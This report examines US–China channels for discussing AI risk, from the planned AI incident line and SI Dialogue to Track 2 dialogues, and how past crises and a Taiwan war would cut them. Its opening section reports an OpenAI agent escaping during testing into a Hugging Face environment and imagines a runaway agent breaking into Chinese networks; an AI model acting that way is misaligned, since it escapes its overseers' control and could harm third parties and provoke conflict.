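# US–China channels on AI risk, ranked by how easily a war would cut them

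## What a US–China AI risk channel is and what it needs to run

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Their officials hold talks about its dangers, their scientists meet and publish joint statements, and think tanks run private dialogues. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping have agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, and in September 2026 their governments agreed to set up a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents. All of these contacts began in peacetime. If fighting began over Taiwan next month, who in each country could still talk to the other side about a dangerous AI system?

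If an American company lost control of an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and the agent began breaking into Chinese networks, officials in Beijing would have good reason to think it was an American attack. Somebody in Washington would need a number to call to tell them quickly that it wasn't. A similar loss of control has already happened in peacetime, when an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into an environment of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that steady communication matters more since that incident.

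In this report, a channel is any continuing means by which people or institutions in the US and China exchange information or commitments about AI risk. A conference that much the same people hold every year counts as a channel, but a one-off conference does not.

### Officials, private experts and the mixture

Diplomats classify contact by who takes part. Track 1 is contact between officials acting for their governments. On September 20, 2026, for example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and were considering a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

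Track 2 dialogues are private meetings of experts and former officials, with no serving officials speaking for a government. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). R. David Edelman, one of the American participants, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability". However, the participants can't make commitments on behalf of their governments.

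Track 1.5 talks bring together private experts and officials who attend unofficially. The best-documented US–China case concerned nuclear weapons, though AI also came up. Roberts (2020) recounts in *Taking Stock* that think-tank experts, retired officers and serving officials "in their private capacities" met 22 times from 2004 to 2019, half the time in Beijing and half in Hawaii.

Writers apply these labels inconsistently. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) treats the nuclear dialogue as Track 1.5 from its start. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), writes in a chapter of *Taking Stock* that the Beijing half became Track 1.5 only in 2009. A 2024 Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn describes later talks in the same series as Track 2. The labels are also hard to apply because one Chinese co-host was affiliated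 with the PLA and the other with the foreign ministry. A meeting that is private for the Americans may be less private for the Chinese, which probably makes it easier for Beijing to stop.

### A meeting, a message or a commitment

The tracks tell us who talks, but not what comes of it, and a war would treat different products differently.

Some channels produce meetings, such as the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, the government talks on AI that the two countries announced in September 2026. The name comes from the Trump administration's term for the technology. The purpose of the talks is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, called a readout. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *China and the United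 States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the talks under a different name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Santoro and Gromoll, who both took part in the nuclear dialogue, estimate that participants needed three to five years to trust each other enough to speak freely. Reaching a shared understanding of basic vocabulary took about as long. Chinese participants understood the American word "deterrence" as something close to blackmail, and looked alarmed when an American proposed to strengthen it. Much of what a long-running dialogue produces is therefore familiarity between particular people, which a later agreement can't quickly restore once it is lost.

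An emergency message, such as a warning about a runaway model, has to reach someone who can act on it, and do so in hours or less. The AI incident channel, the direct line that the governments agreed on in September, is meant to carry such messages. Stan notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsement yields only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

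There are also standing commitments, which need no flights or phone calls once the leaders have made them. For example, Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Each government keeps or breaks such a promise at home, so it can survive without contact between them. But it is very hard to check, since neither government can see from outside whether a person approved the other's strike.

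### The five supports

Anything a channel needs in order to run counts here as a support, and five of them cover most cases:

- Permission is a government's consent, open or tacit, that its officials or citizens take part.
- Travel means that participants can get visas and flights and cross the border at the other end.
- Money pays for tickets, rooms, interpreters and the staff who organise it all.
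- Legal cover is a participant's reasonable confidence that taking part will not break a sanction, an export rule or a security law in either country.
- A working line is a telephone, video or data connection with somebody at the far end who picks up.

Few channels need all five. An alert line can run without travel, but a conference needs a lot of it, although a video call can sometimes replace the trip. In September 2020, during the pandemic, a dozen experts from each country reviewed the nuclear dialogue online. Only permission seems necessary for every channel, including standing commitments, because a government can always withdraw a commitment.

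A channel can depend on a single funder, as the nuclear dialogue did. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for almost all of it. By Roberts's figures, this came to about $5 million over 15 years, or some $230,000 a meeting, a tiny sum in a defence budget. When the agency ended its funding in 2019, the meetings stopped, even though flights and phones were still working. After the pandemic, semi-official talks resumed on wider security and energy questions, but Dawn's report mentions only one meeting, in Shanghai, that discussed nuclear weapons in any detail.

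The example is imperfect because the Pentagon agency chose to stop paying rather than running out of money. It stopped because Beijing kept refusing to move to official talks and the Chinese delegations had become more junior. The Chinese side had also failed to hold the Beijing rounds in 2018 and 2019. Permission was therefore already weakening before the funding ended. In wartime, too, a channel will often lose one support because another has weakened.

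Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that Washington and Beijing can sustain risk talks when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. The advice looks sound for peacetime. All three conditions give governments reasons to keep permitting talks, but they would not help delegates travel if a war closed the airports.

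### Three ways to stop

A government can choose to suspend a channel. In April 2008 the two defence ministries held an experts' seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon and planned another. Later that year, after Washington decided to sell arms to Taiwan, a general suspension of military exchanges stopped the second seminar, and Yao writes that the momentum for an official dialogue between the two nuclear commands never recovered. Arms sales disrupted the unofficial dialogue less. Santoro and Gromoll recall that they caused indignation at the meetings, which usually went ahead without much delay.

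That contrast supports the common view that unofficial talks can continue when official ones break down. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) recommends Track 1.5 partly as a fallback for such times. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, met Chinese counterparts outside Beijing for a Track 2 dialogue on nuclear security, although rivalry had "derailed official engagement" on the subject (NTI 2026). However, all of this evidence comes from periods of tension short of war, when experts could still travel to meet each other.

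A channel lapses when its participants cannot meet in person. Nobody decides to end it, so nobody is responsible for restarting it. Neither government had objected to the nuclear security dialogue. According to NTI (2024), it began in 2018 and held its first in-person meeting since the pandemic only in January 2024.

A channel can also fail because no one at the other end replies, even though the line works and the agreement is in force. A mild version of this happened in routine diplomacy after the two governments held official talks on nuclear arms in November 2023. The talks stalled, and a senior American official publicly complained about China's response. In an emergency, silence is the worst of the three failures because it could mean refusal, confusion or a broken cable, whereas after a suspension the caller at least knows to try another route.

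It can be hard to tell from outside which failure has occurred. Officers from China's missile force did not turn up at the last round of the nuclear dialogue. Santoro and Gromoll could not say whether this was a protest against US sanctions or, as they thought more likely, trouble with customs and immigration.

### Taiwan and the stages of a war

How much a conflict would damage these channels depends on how far it has escalated. Stage 1 is pressure without shooting, such as a blockade. Stage 2 is limited fighting that lasts weeks at most. Stage 3 is sustained war. A real conflict might skip a stage or return to an earlier one. The United States and China have never fought a war with these channels in place, so any claim about how the channels would fare in Stage 2 or 3 is inference.

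Taiwan is the most likely cause of a US–China war because Beijing itself warns of conflict over it. In its readout of the May 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi in Beijing, China called the island the most important issue between the two countries and said that mishandling it would bring "clashes and even conflicts". Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, pairs this warning with Trump's remarks after the summit, which suggested reservations about fighting so far from the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that US policy on Taiwan had not changed.

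So Washington might stay out, in which case the stages would describe a war between China and Taiwan. Telephone lines between Washington and Beijing would very likely keep working, and some flights might continue. Permission and legal cover would be less certain, because the United States could impose sanctions and China could retaliate. Relations could also suffer even if the United States did not fight. It did not join the fighting when Russia invaded Ukraine, yet Santoro (2022) observes in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the invasion led to a breakdown in US–Russia relations.

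The earlier in these stages a channel stops working, the more fragile it is. If two channels stop in the same stage, the one that takes longer to restore is more fragile. For example, if a phone line and a scientists' conference both stopped in Stage 1, the conference would count as more fragile, since a government can reconnect a phone line in an afternoon. Fragility doesn't measure importance, because a very sturdy channel may carry almost no useful information.

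### The channels

Some of these channels were barely in place by late 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September both governments confirmed the plan for an AI incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications. Xinhua adds that the two militaries intend to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In mid-November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still described the alert line as something the dialogue would create. The order of the table is not a ranking.

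| Channel | Track | What it delivers | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI Dialogue | 1 | Meetings | Government talks on AI risks and benefits, successor to the 2024 talks in Geneva |
| AI incident channel | 1 | Emergency messages | A direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents |
| Military crisis communications | 1 | Emergency messages | Contact between the two armed forces, not specific to AI but able to carry a warning about it |
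| Leaders' meetings and statements | 1 | Standing commitments | The Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement in military decisions; their next meeting is due in mid-December in Miami |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | 2 | Meetings | A series of private meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists |
| Joint research and published work | None | Information | Papers and findings that researchers in one country write with, or read from, the other |
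| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | 2 | Meetings | Experts and former officials on AI and national security, since 2019 |
| Other think-tank dialogues | 1.5 or 2 | Meetings | Smaller or broader series in which AI is one subject among several |
| Company contacts | 2 | Meetings and information | Exchanges on safety between people at AI developers in the two countries |

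## How governments have suspended contact in past crises

Government permission is the only thing every channel needs, and both governments have a long history of withdrawing it. Since 1989 they have broken off contact over the killing of protesters, an embassy bombing, a mid-air collision, a politician's trip and repeated arms sales. Most of these breaks have a start date and at least a rough end date, so we can compare how long they lasted.

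### Who can withdraw permission

More than one part of the US government can suspend contact with China. President George H.W. Bush suspended military contacts in June 1989, after the Chinese army killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. In February 1990, Congress wrote sanctions on arms sales and other cooperation into law, but let the president waive them in the national interest. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a history written for Congress, dates the resumption of exchanges to 1993, under President Bill Clinton.

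A defense secretary can also cut contacts, but the White House can overrule the Pentagon. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, and the PLA held the 24 crew members for 11 days. On April 30, a Pentagon memo outlined a suspension of contacts with the PLA. The White House objected, so Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved contacts case by case instead. He ruled out social events and visits by ships and aircraft because, he said, "it really wasn't business as usual".

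Beijing's decisions are harder to see from outside. In August 2022 the foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended work on policing, migration and climate (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). No single ministry runs all of those, so the order presumably came from the leadership above the ministries. The same evening the Hong Kong SAR Government (2022) promised to "fully support and facilitate" Beijing's measures and said it was in touch with the central authorities.

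None of the eight measures mentioned universities or think tanks, but these may not need a written order to suspend contact. A Chinese dean who reads such an announcement can infer that it would be unwise to host Americans just then. Institutes with ties to a ministry or the PLA, like both Chinese hosts of the old nuclear dialogue, can ask their contacts there. This is inference, and the process may well vary between institutions.

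Even an official invitation may not protect a visitor. According to *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), China detained Min Zin, an American researcher on Southeast Asia, soon after the May 2026 summit, while he was at an academic conference "at the invitation of the Chinese government". One such case could deter many American academics from visiting China, even if their Chinese hosts want them to come.

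A government can show anger by cutting talks with almost no immediate harm to itself. Tariffs hurt a country's own importers, and military exercises use fuel and risk accidents, but the same officials can rearrange a cancelled meeting later. Cancelling also takes away something the other side wants. Kan describes a dispute in Washington over whether American officials value military contacts so much that they give the PLA leverage. The PLA suspended exchanges after the arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and again after those in January 2010. The Pentagon called this "continued politicization".

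### The Belgrade bombing, 1999

During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in May 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. NATO said it was a mistake, but many people in China thought it was deliberate. Days later, on May 10, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported that China had suspended high-level military contacts and postponed consultations on weapons proliferation, arms control and human rights. The United States had postponed all official visits to China after violent anti-American demonstrations there, partly to keep its officials safe.

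Six months later, Defense Secretary William Cohen said the Chinese had signalled they were willing to reopen military contacts. *China Hints at Possible Talks with U.S. Military* (Diamond, 1999) lists the contacts that had stopped as regular meetings of senior officers, simulations, port calls and exchanges between officer schools. General Xiong Guangkai, the highest-ranking Chinese officer to visit since the bombing, flew to Washington in January 2000.

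Arms control talks took longer to resume. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Quietly Rekindle Key Discussions*, from April 2000, reports that China's top arms negotiator had said three months earlier that Beijing was "not in the mood" to discuss the subject. In March Beijing accepted a visit from an American nonproliferation official, but the two sides talked mainly about a coming UN conference. By April the Chinese foreign ministry had agreed to resume formal talks and was still arranging them.

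The human rights dialogue fared worst. China's foreign ministry had refused even to take American officials' calls about individual prisoners, and nobody expected the formal dialogue to return. The dialogue had been in trouble before the bombing because Washington had sponsored a UN resolution criticising China's human rights record. Informal contact recovered, and Beijing gave a private rights organisation in San Francisco information about a group of prisoners.

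China had demanded a "satisfactory accounting" of the bombing before full exchanges could resume. It resumed much of the contact without ever accepting the American explanation. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing would keep repeating the demand whenever it wanted to take a harder line, partly to look strong to a nationalistic public.

### The eight measures of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China responded with large military exercises around the island and, on August 5, with eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military meetings: talks between theatre commanders (the senior officers who would run operations in the region), the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and maritime safety meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It also suspended talks on climate change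 and cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, and drugs.

The announcement gave American officers reason to wonder whether Beijing had cancelled one conversation or cut the whole channel. The ministry's English text says it cancelled the theatre commanders' "talk", while *ITOW* (2022), a translation from the Chinese by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, says it cancelled a phone call.

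Beijing did not suspend contact between the presidents or the foreign ministers, trade talks, or the telephone links between the two defence ministries. But Chinese officials had left American calls unanswered in 2001, and did so again in 2023.

Climate talks were the first to resume. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restart them in Bali in November 2022, a little over three months after the suspension. They did not agree to restart military talks until their next meeting, in California in November 2023. In between, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and relations worsened again for reasons unrelated to Pelosi's visit. Policy talks took place in January 2024, the maritime group met in April, and the theatre commanders did not speak until September.

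The climate suspension suggests that a shared danger may not protect talks on AI risk. Climate change had no connection to Taiwan and both countries had an interest in the talks, yet Beijing cut them on the same day as the military talks. However, the climate talks resumed after a shorter break than any other channel on the list with a clear restart date.

### Arms-control talks since July 2024

The United States and China held official talks on nuclear arms in November 2023 but never held a second round. On July 17, 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that Beijing had decided to "hold off" on one because of American arms sales to Taiwan. He added that China would keep communicating if the United States respected its "core interests". The State Department replied that tying the talks to the arms sales "undermines strategic stability". It also accused China of following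 Russia's lead, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists the government-run sales to Taiwan that Washington had approved since the November meeting. They totaled just over $1 billion and included two batches of military electronics worth $300 million and $75 million, $300 million in spare parts for F-16 fighters, and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions. Congress had also appropriated $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan.

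This suspension was much narrower than the one in 2022, as Beijing stopped one set of talks and let others continue or resume. The theatre commanders' conversation took place eight weeks after Lin's announcement. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although their officials were still not meeting about those weapons. But military contact was patchy. China's defence minister declined a meeting with his American counterpart that same month. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described this as the first breakdown in a year.

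It is unclear whether the suspension has ended. American officials said in September 2026 that the Trump administration had been talking quietly with China about its growing arsenal and an alleged Chinese nuclear test in 2020, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty, including China and the United States, met in New York in early October. On November 19, Trump, Xi and Russia's President Vladimir Putin announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps for managing those risks, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. The United States and China last held a full meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023.

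The quiet talks of 2026 took place on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings. Some arms-control contact also resumed behind the scenes at international forums in 2000. A government that has publicly refused to meet can talk privately at the UN without announcing that it has changed its mind.

### Visits as leverage in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced $11.1 billion in arms for Taiwan, more than ten times the value of the sales Liang lists. Beijing cut surprisingly little contact in response. It cancelled negotiations over a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, according to the Financial Times' *Pentagon official’s Beijing visit in doubt over $14bn US arms package*. The size of an arms sale is evidently a poor guide to how much contact Beijing will cut.

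By May 2026 Colby was again discussing a trip, but Beijing signalled it could not approve one until Trump decided on a further $14 billion arms package. The Standard's *Pentagon officials Beijing visit in doubt over 14 billion US arms package* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this account. A week earlier, Pete Hegseth had accompanied Trump to Beijing, the first visit there by a US defense secretary since 2018.

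The next threat, in September, was to a visit by Xi himself. China told Washington that it would cancel the visit if the United States approved new arms sales before then, according to several people quoted in The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). One of them said that China was "not hindering dialogue". The visit went ahead, as The Straits Times' *Trump offered to sell arms to China, US ambassador says* (2026) confirms, and the package was still on hold on September 29, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). Because Trump didn't approve the sale, it is unknown whether China would have cancelled the visit.

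Analysts disagree about what Beijing wanted. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute told the Financial Times in May that China would use Pentagon visits as leverage to delay, divide or downgrade the package. Dennis Wilder, a former senior CIA analyst of China, thought the aim was mainly to spare Xi embarrassment around his trip. If Wilder is right, the pressure should ease when no summit is coming up, though Trump and Xi now meet so often that such periods are rare.

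Lower-level military contact grew during the dispute. The two sides were discussing better communication channels in the week of the summit, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which carries the American account, says the officials discussed additional channels for managing a crisis. In Xinhua's *Chinese and U.S. Defense Establishments Maintain Coordination* (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said the talks covered how to "avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation".

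The maritime safety talks, which Beijing cancelled in 2022, had also resumed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports three days of meetings in Shanghai in November and an agreed agenda for 2027. All of this happened after Trump had put the arms package on hold, so it is little evidence of how the same meetings would fare if he approved it.

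### How long the channels stayed shut

The table measures the time from each suspension to the first real meeting or visit. For climate talks, it uses the date the presidents agreed to restart them, because that is the clearest date. It omits cooperation on migrants, legal assistance and transnational crime, which have no clear restart date.

| Trigger | Who cut | Channel | Return | Months shut |
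|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen, June 1989 | US | Military contacts | Autumn 1993 | About 52 |
| Belgrade bombing, May 1999 | China | Senior military contacts | January 2000 | 8 |
| Belgrade bombing, May 1999 | China | Arms control and nonproliferation | Agreed, but not restarted, by April 2000 | At least 11 |
| Belgrade bombing, May 1999 | China | Formal human rights dialogue | Still shut in April 2000 | At least 11 |
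| Aircraft collision, April 2001 | US | Defense Consultative Talks | Late 2002 | About 19 |
| Pelosi visit, August 2022 | China | Climate talks | November 2022 | 3 |
| Pelosi visit, August 2022 | China | Defense Policy Coordination Talks | January 2024 | 17 |
| Pelosi visit, August 2022 | China | Counternarcotics | January 2024 | 18 |
| Pelosi visit, August 2022 | China | Maritime safety meetings | April 2024 | 20 |
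| Pelosi visit, August 2022 | China | Theatre commanders' talks | September 2024 | 25 |
| Arms sales, July 2024 | China | Nuclear arms-control talks | Quiet talks reported in September 2026, no formal round by December | Over 28 |

Eight of these suspensions have a known end, and their median length is about a year and a half. Five of the eight come from a single crisis, so the median deserves little weight. The two longest also differ in who imposed them and why. Washington imposed the 1989 suspension over China's treatment of its own citizens, and Congress backed it with a law. Beijing imposed the 2024 suspension over a grievance that recurs with every arms sale.

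The subject of the talks doesn't predict which will resume first. Military contacts resumed first in 2000, but after 2022 they resumed more than a year later than climate talks. Meetings between leaders are a better guide. Rumsfeld resumed the Defense Consultative Talks after President Jiang Zemin visited President George W. Bush in Texas in October 2002. The climate and military talks of the 2020s also restarted after presidential meetings. Even the military visits that resumed in January 2000 came four months after Jiang met President Bill Clinton in Auckland, although China also wanted American help at the time with its trade status and its entry into the World Trade Organization. If a crisis also stopped the leaders from meeting, the other channels would lose their usual way of restarting.

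### Unofficial talks in 2022 and 2023

It is hard to tell whether private experts kept talking in the last months of 2022 while officials did not, because China's pandemic border controls lasted until January 2023. Few foreigners could have attended a meeting in China even with Beijing's approval. The pandemic had also halted the in-person meetings of NTI's nuclear security dialogue well before Pelosi's trip.

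The evidence is better for 2023, when two new unofficial channels on AI began while official military ones were shut. People from American AI companies met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October, and the scientists of IDAIS held their first meeting in England in October. All three meetings came before Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also continued through the period.

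These meetings took place outside China, so the Chinese side didn't have to host Americans. But Chinese participants still had to leave the country and return to jobs at institutions that the state can punish, so Beijing must at least have tolerated their attendance. Its 2022 suspension therefore seems to have covered only officials, though we can't tell from a few meetings how many others fell through without public notice.

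### From these crises to a war

None of these crises involved sustained fighting. The one that came closest to a war over Taiwan was in August 2022, when Chinese forces held exercises around the island, and neither side fired on the other. These crises are therefore evidence only about peacetime or, at most, the edge of Stage 1.

Past suspensions are a better guide to the order in which a war would cut channels than to how long they would stay closed. A government that suspends talks as a signal expects to resume them, because the offer to resume is part of its leverage. In a sustained war, neither side would be saving the talks as a bargaining chip, so they could stay suspended for far longer than those in the table. A brief clash might instead lead to a shorter suspension if both governments urgently needed to arrange a ceasefire.

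According to the Arms Control Association, the United States held three strategic stability meetings with Russia under the Biden administration, then broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It did so even though it was not fighting in the war. The three-way dialogue of November 2026 came four years and nine months after the invasion.

Beijing tends to cut many channels on the same day, so comparing what it cuts with what it spares is more useful than looking at the order. It has usually cut scheduled meetings of officials and spared contact between leaders and between private experts. The SI Dialogue is a scheduled meeting of officials, so Beijing would probably cut it early in Stage 1, perhaps within days of a blockade.

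A real danger of escalation could plausibly change this behaviour. Cancelling a seminar over an arms sale risks very little, but silence between two nuclear powers whose ships are shooting at each other could be catastrophic, and leaders who understood that would keep talking. Some of the record supports this argument. Beijing left the presidents' contact and the defence telephone links off its list in 2022. In recent years the Pentagon has pushed for better communication as Chinese exercises around Taiwan became more aggressive, and by November 2026 the PLA was meeting with it to discuss the issue. The White House's refusal to suspend all military contacts in 2001 is weaker evidence, because the American crew was already home by then.

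In August 2022, Beijing cancelled maritime safety meetings with the United States while its own forces were crowding the sea and air around Taiwan, when an accident was more likely than usual. This counts against the argument that governments keep channels open when danger rises. Danger makes a channel more valuable to both sides, but that also gives a government more leverage when it threatens to cut the channel.

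The argument that fear of escalation keeps channels open is more convincing for emergency lines and leaders' contact than for regular meetings. A president who fears nuclear war needs one line that someone will answer, but he can manage without a working group for a year. Fear of escalation might therefore keep the AI incident channel open through the early fighting, but it would do much less to preserve the SI Dialogue.

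## What war would do to travel, money, legal cover and communication lines

The US and China would have practical trouble keeping a channel open during a war, even if both governments wanted to. Fighting would affect travel, money, legal cover and communication lines at different times, and travel is already getting harder.

### Who can leave China

In 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but did not ban such trips. By May 2026 some AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg report carried in ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Some private engineers already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily need approval. Officials now select people for the restrictions based on their importance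 to the country rather than their rank or employer, and it is unclear how many people are covered.

In September the restrictions were extended to families. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site summarising a later Bloomberg report, says that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. Some of them presumably still travel, since this is not a blanket ban, but Beijing has more leverage over a delegate whose family has to stay in China.

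China's State Council also issued a new regulation, announced in Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), which took effect on September 15. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other bodies can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read this as ruling out a ban based only on someone's job or employer, so the approvals that Bloomberg describes seem to go beyond Article 4. In a column, the Japanese company Timewell (2026) found no reported use of the new power as of November 6.

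Two less noticed articles could matter more in a war. Under Article 2 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in Sinocism's translation, officials are to "dissuade" citizens, when necessary, from visiting the most dangerous countries, and war counts as one of the dangers. Beijing could apply that to the United States in Stage 1 without a new law. Article 6 lets the authorities keep an exit ban secret from its target if national security is at stake, so a scientist might learn of the ban only at the airport.

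Retired officials, who fill many seats at unofficial dialogues, also face travel restrictions. While China was revising its state secrets law, the South China Morning Post reported that state employees with access to confidential information would need approval to travel overseas, including for a period after they leave the job.

In 2020 President Trump barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States over links to China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, although Trump later said he would welcome Chinese students in large numbers. A president can suspend the entry of a class of foreigners by proclamation, so the United States could cut off visas in Stage 1 as quickly as China could cut off exit approvals.

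Americans also have to consider whether they could get home. China says that Min Zin, the American it detained in June, is suspected of breaking its law. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the case shows China might be able to stop a wide and "potentially arbitrary" range of people from leaving (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Many American universities would probably stop staff from going to China well before any fighting began.

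### Flights and the five-powers clause

Airlines can't fly without insurance, and insurers can cancel cover before governments close the airspace. Treanor's *Notices of review or cancellation* describes marine insurers cancelling war cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz during fighting in the Middle East, with suggestions that aviation insurers might follow. Even in peacetime, some insurers in the separate market for political violence cover were excluding Taiwan completely and most were limiting their exposure to between $10 million and $25 million, InsuranceAsia News reported in August 2023. A blockade would presumably make cover for flights near Taiwan scarce or very expensive, but flights between the United States and northern China could continue on routes well away from the island.

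Stage 2 could be much worse because aviation policies commonly include a Cold War clause that automatically ends or suspends war cover if war breaks out between any two of the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. The wording printed in King Air Magazine (2022) applies "whether there be a declaration of war or not". According to the insurance broker Gallagher's *Automatic Termination of AV52 Cover* (2023), automatic termination would ground aircraft worldwide, wherever the fighting was. Most airlines' cover involves more than 30 underwriters, and each would have to agree to restore it.

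Gallagher sells a product meant to fill this gap, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Its article is mainly about a nuclear detonation, the other event that triggers termination. Insurers have since agreed to a 48-hour delay, according to Insurance Business' *Outdated nuclear clause leaves aviation exposed to global grounding risk*, which also focuses on the nuclear case.

One exchange of fire between two ships might not count as an "outbreak of war", and insurers and airlines could argue about it for years. If the United States stayed out, a war between China and Taiwan would not trigger the clause, since Taiwan is not one of the five. Governments would also have strong reasons to insure their airlines themselves, as several did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A worldwide grounding would therefore probably last days or weeks, but direct flights between the two enemies would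 stay suspended for much longer.

Even in a sustained war, some people can travel if both governments arrange it. In 1942 the United States and Japan exchanged diplomats and civilians at a port in neutral Portuguese East Africa, using ships that each side had promised not to attack. The voyages took weeks. A few scientists could in principle meet in the same way, but only if both countries' leaders thought the subject was important enough to guarantee them safe passage.

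### What video calls and third countries can replace

Meeting in Geneva or Singapore solves the entry problem. Americans don't risk detention in China, Chinese participants don't need American visas, and neither government has to be seen as the host. But Chinese participants still need to leave China, and the new approvals apply to any foreign trip. Moving a meeting from Boston to Geneva therefore helps much less with a DeepSeek engineer than with a professor whom Beijing lets travel freely. Nobody could fly to Geneva while the five-powers clause kept aircraft grounded.

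A conference held abroad can still be subject to American law. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, is taking place in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris this year, according to NeurIPS (2026). Its parent foundation is under US jurisdiction, so American sanctions apply to it in all three cities.

Video calls need no visas, aircraft or hotel rooms. They work reasonably well for presenting results, editing a text or keeping up contact between people who already know each other, which is roughly how the nuclear dialogue used them in 2020. They are much worse for frank, informal conversation, because nobody on the call can be sure who else is listening or recording. If trust takes years to build, as it did in the nuclear dialogue, an online dialogue in wartime would rely mostly on trust its members had built earlier, and new members would have little chance to earn it.

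### Who pays, and who stops paying

Unofficial dialogues are cheap, and a small meeting of AI experts need not cost more than a round of the nuclear dialogue did. Foundations and wealthy donors in the United States and Europe usually pay for the Western side. Most Chinese participants work at universities and institutes that depend on the state, so the state often pays for their time and travel. Few organisers publish full accounts, so it is hard to know how many dialogues have a second funder ready if the first withdraws.

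If each side buys its own tickets, almost no money has to cross the border. But since 2017, a Western foundation that wants to pay for a meeting inside China has needed either a registered office there, under police supervision, or a Chinese partner that files for a temporary activity and handles the money. Both routes depend on officials who could stop approving such events in Stage 1.

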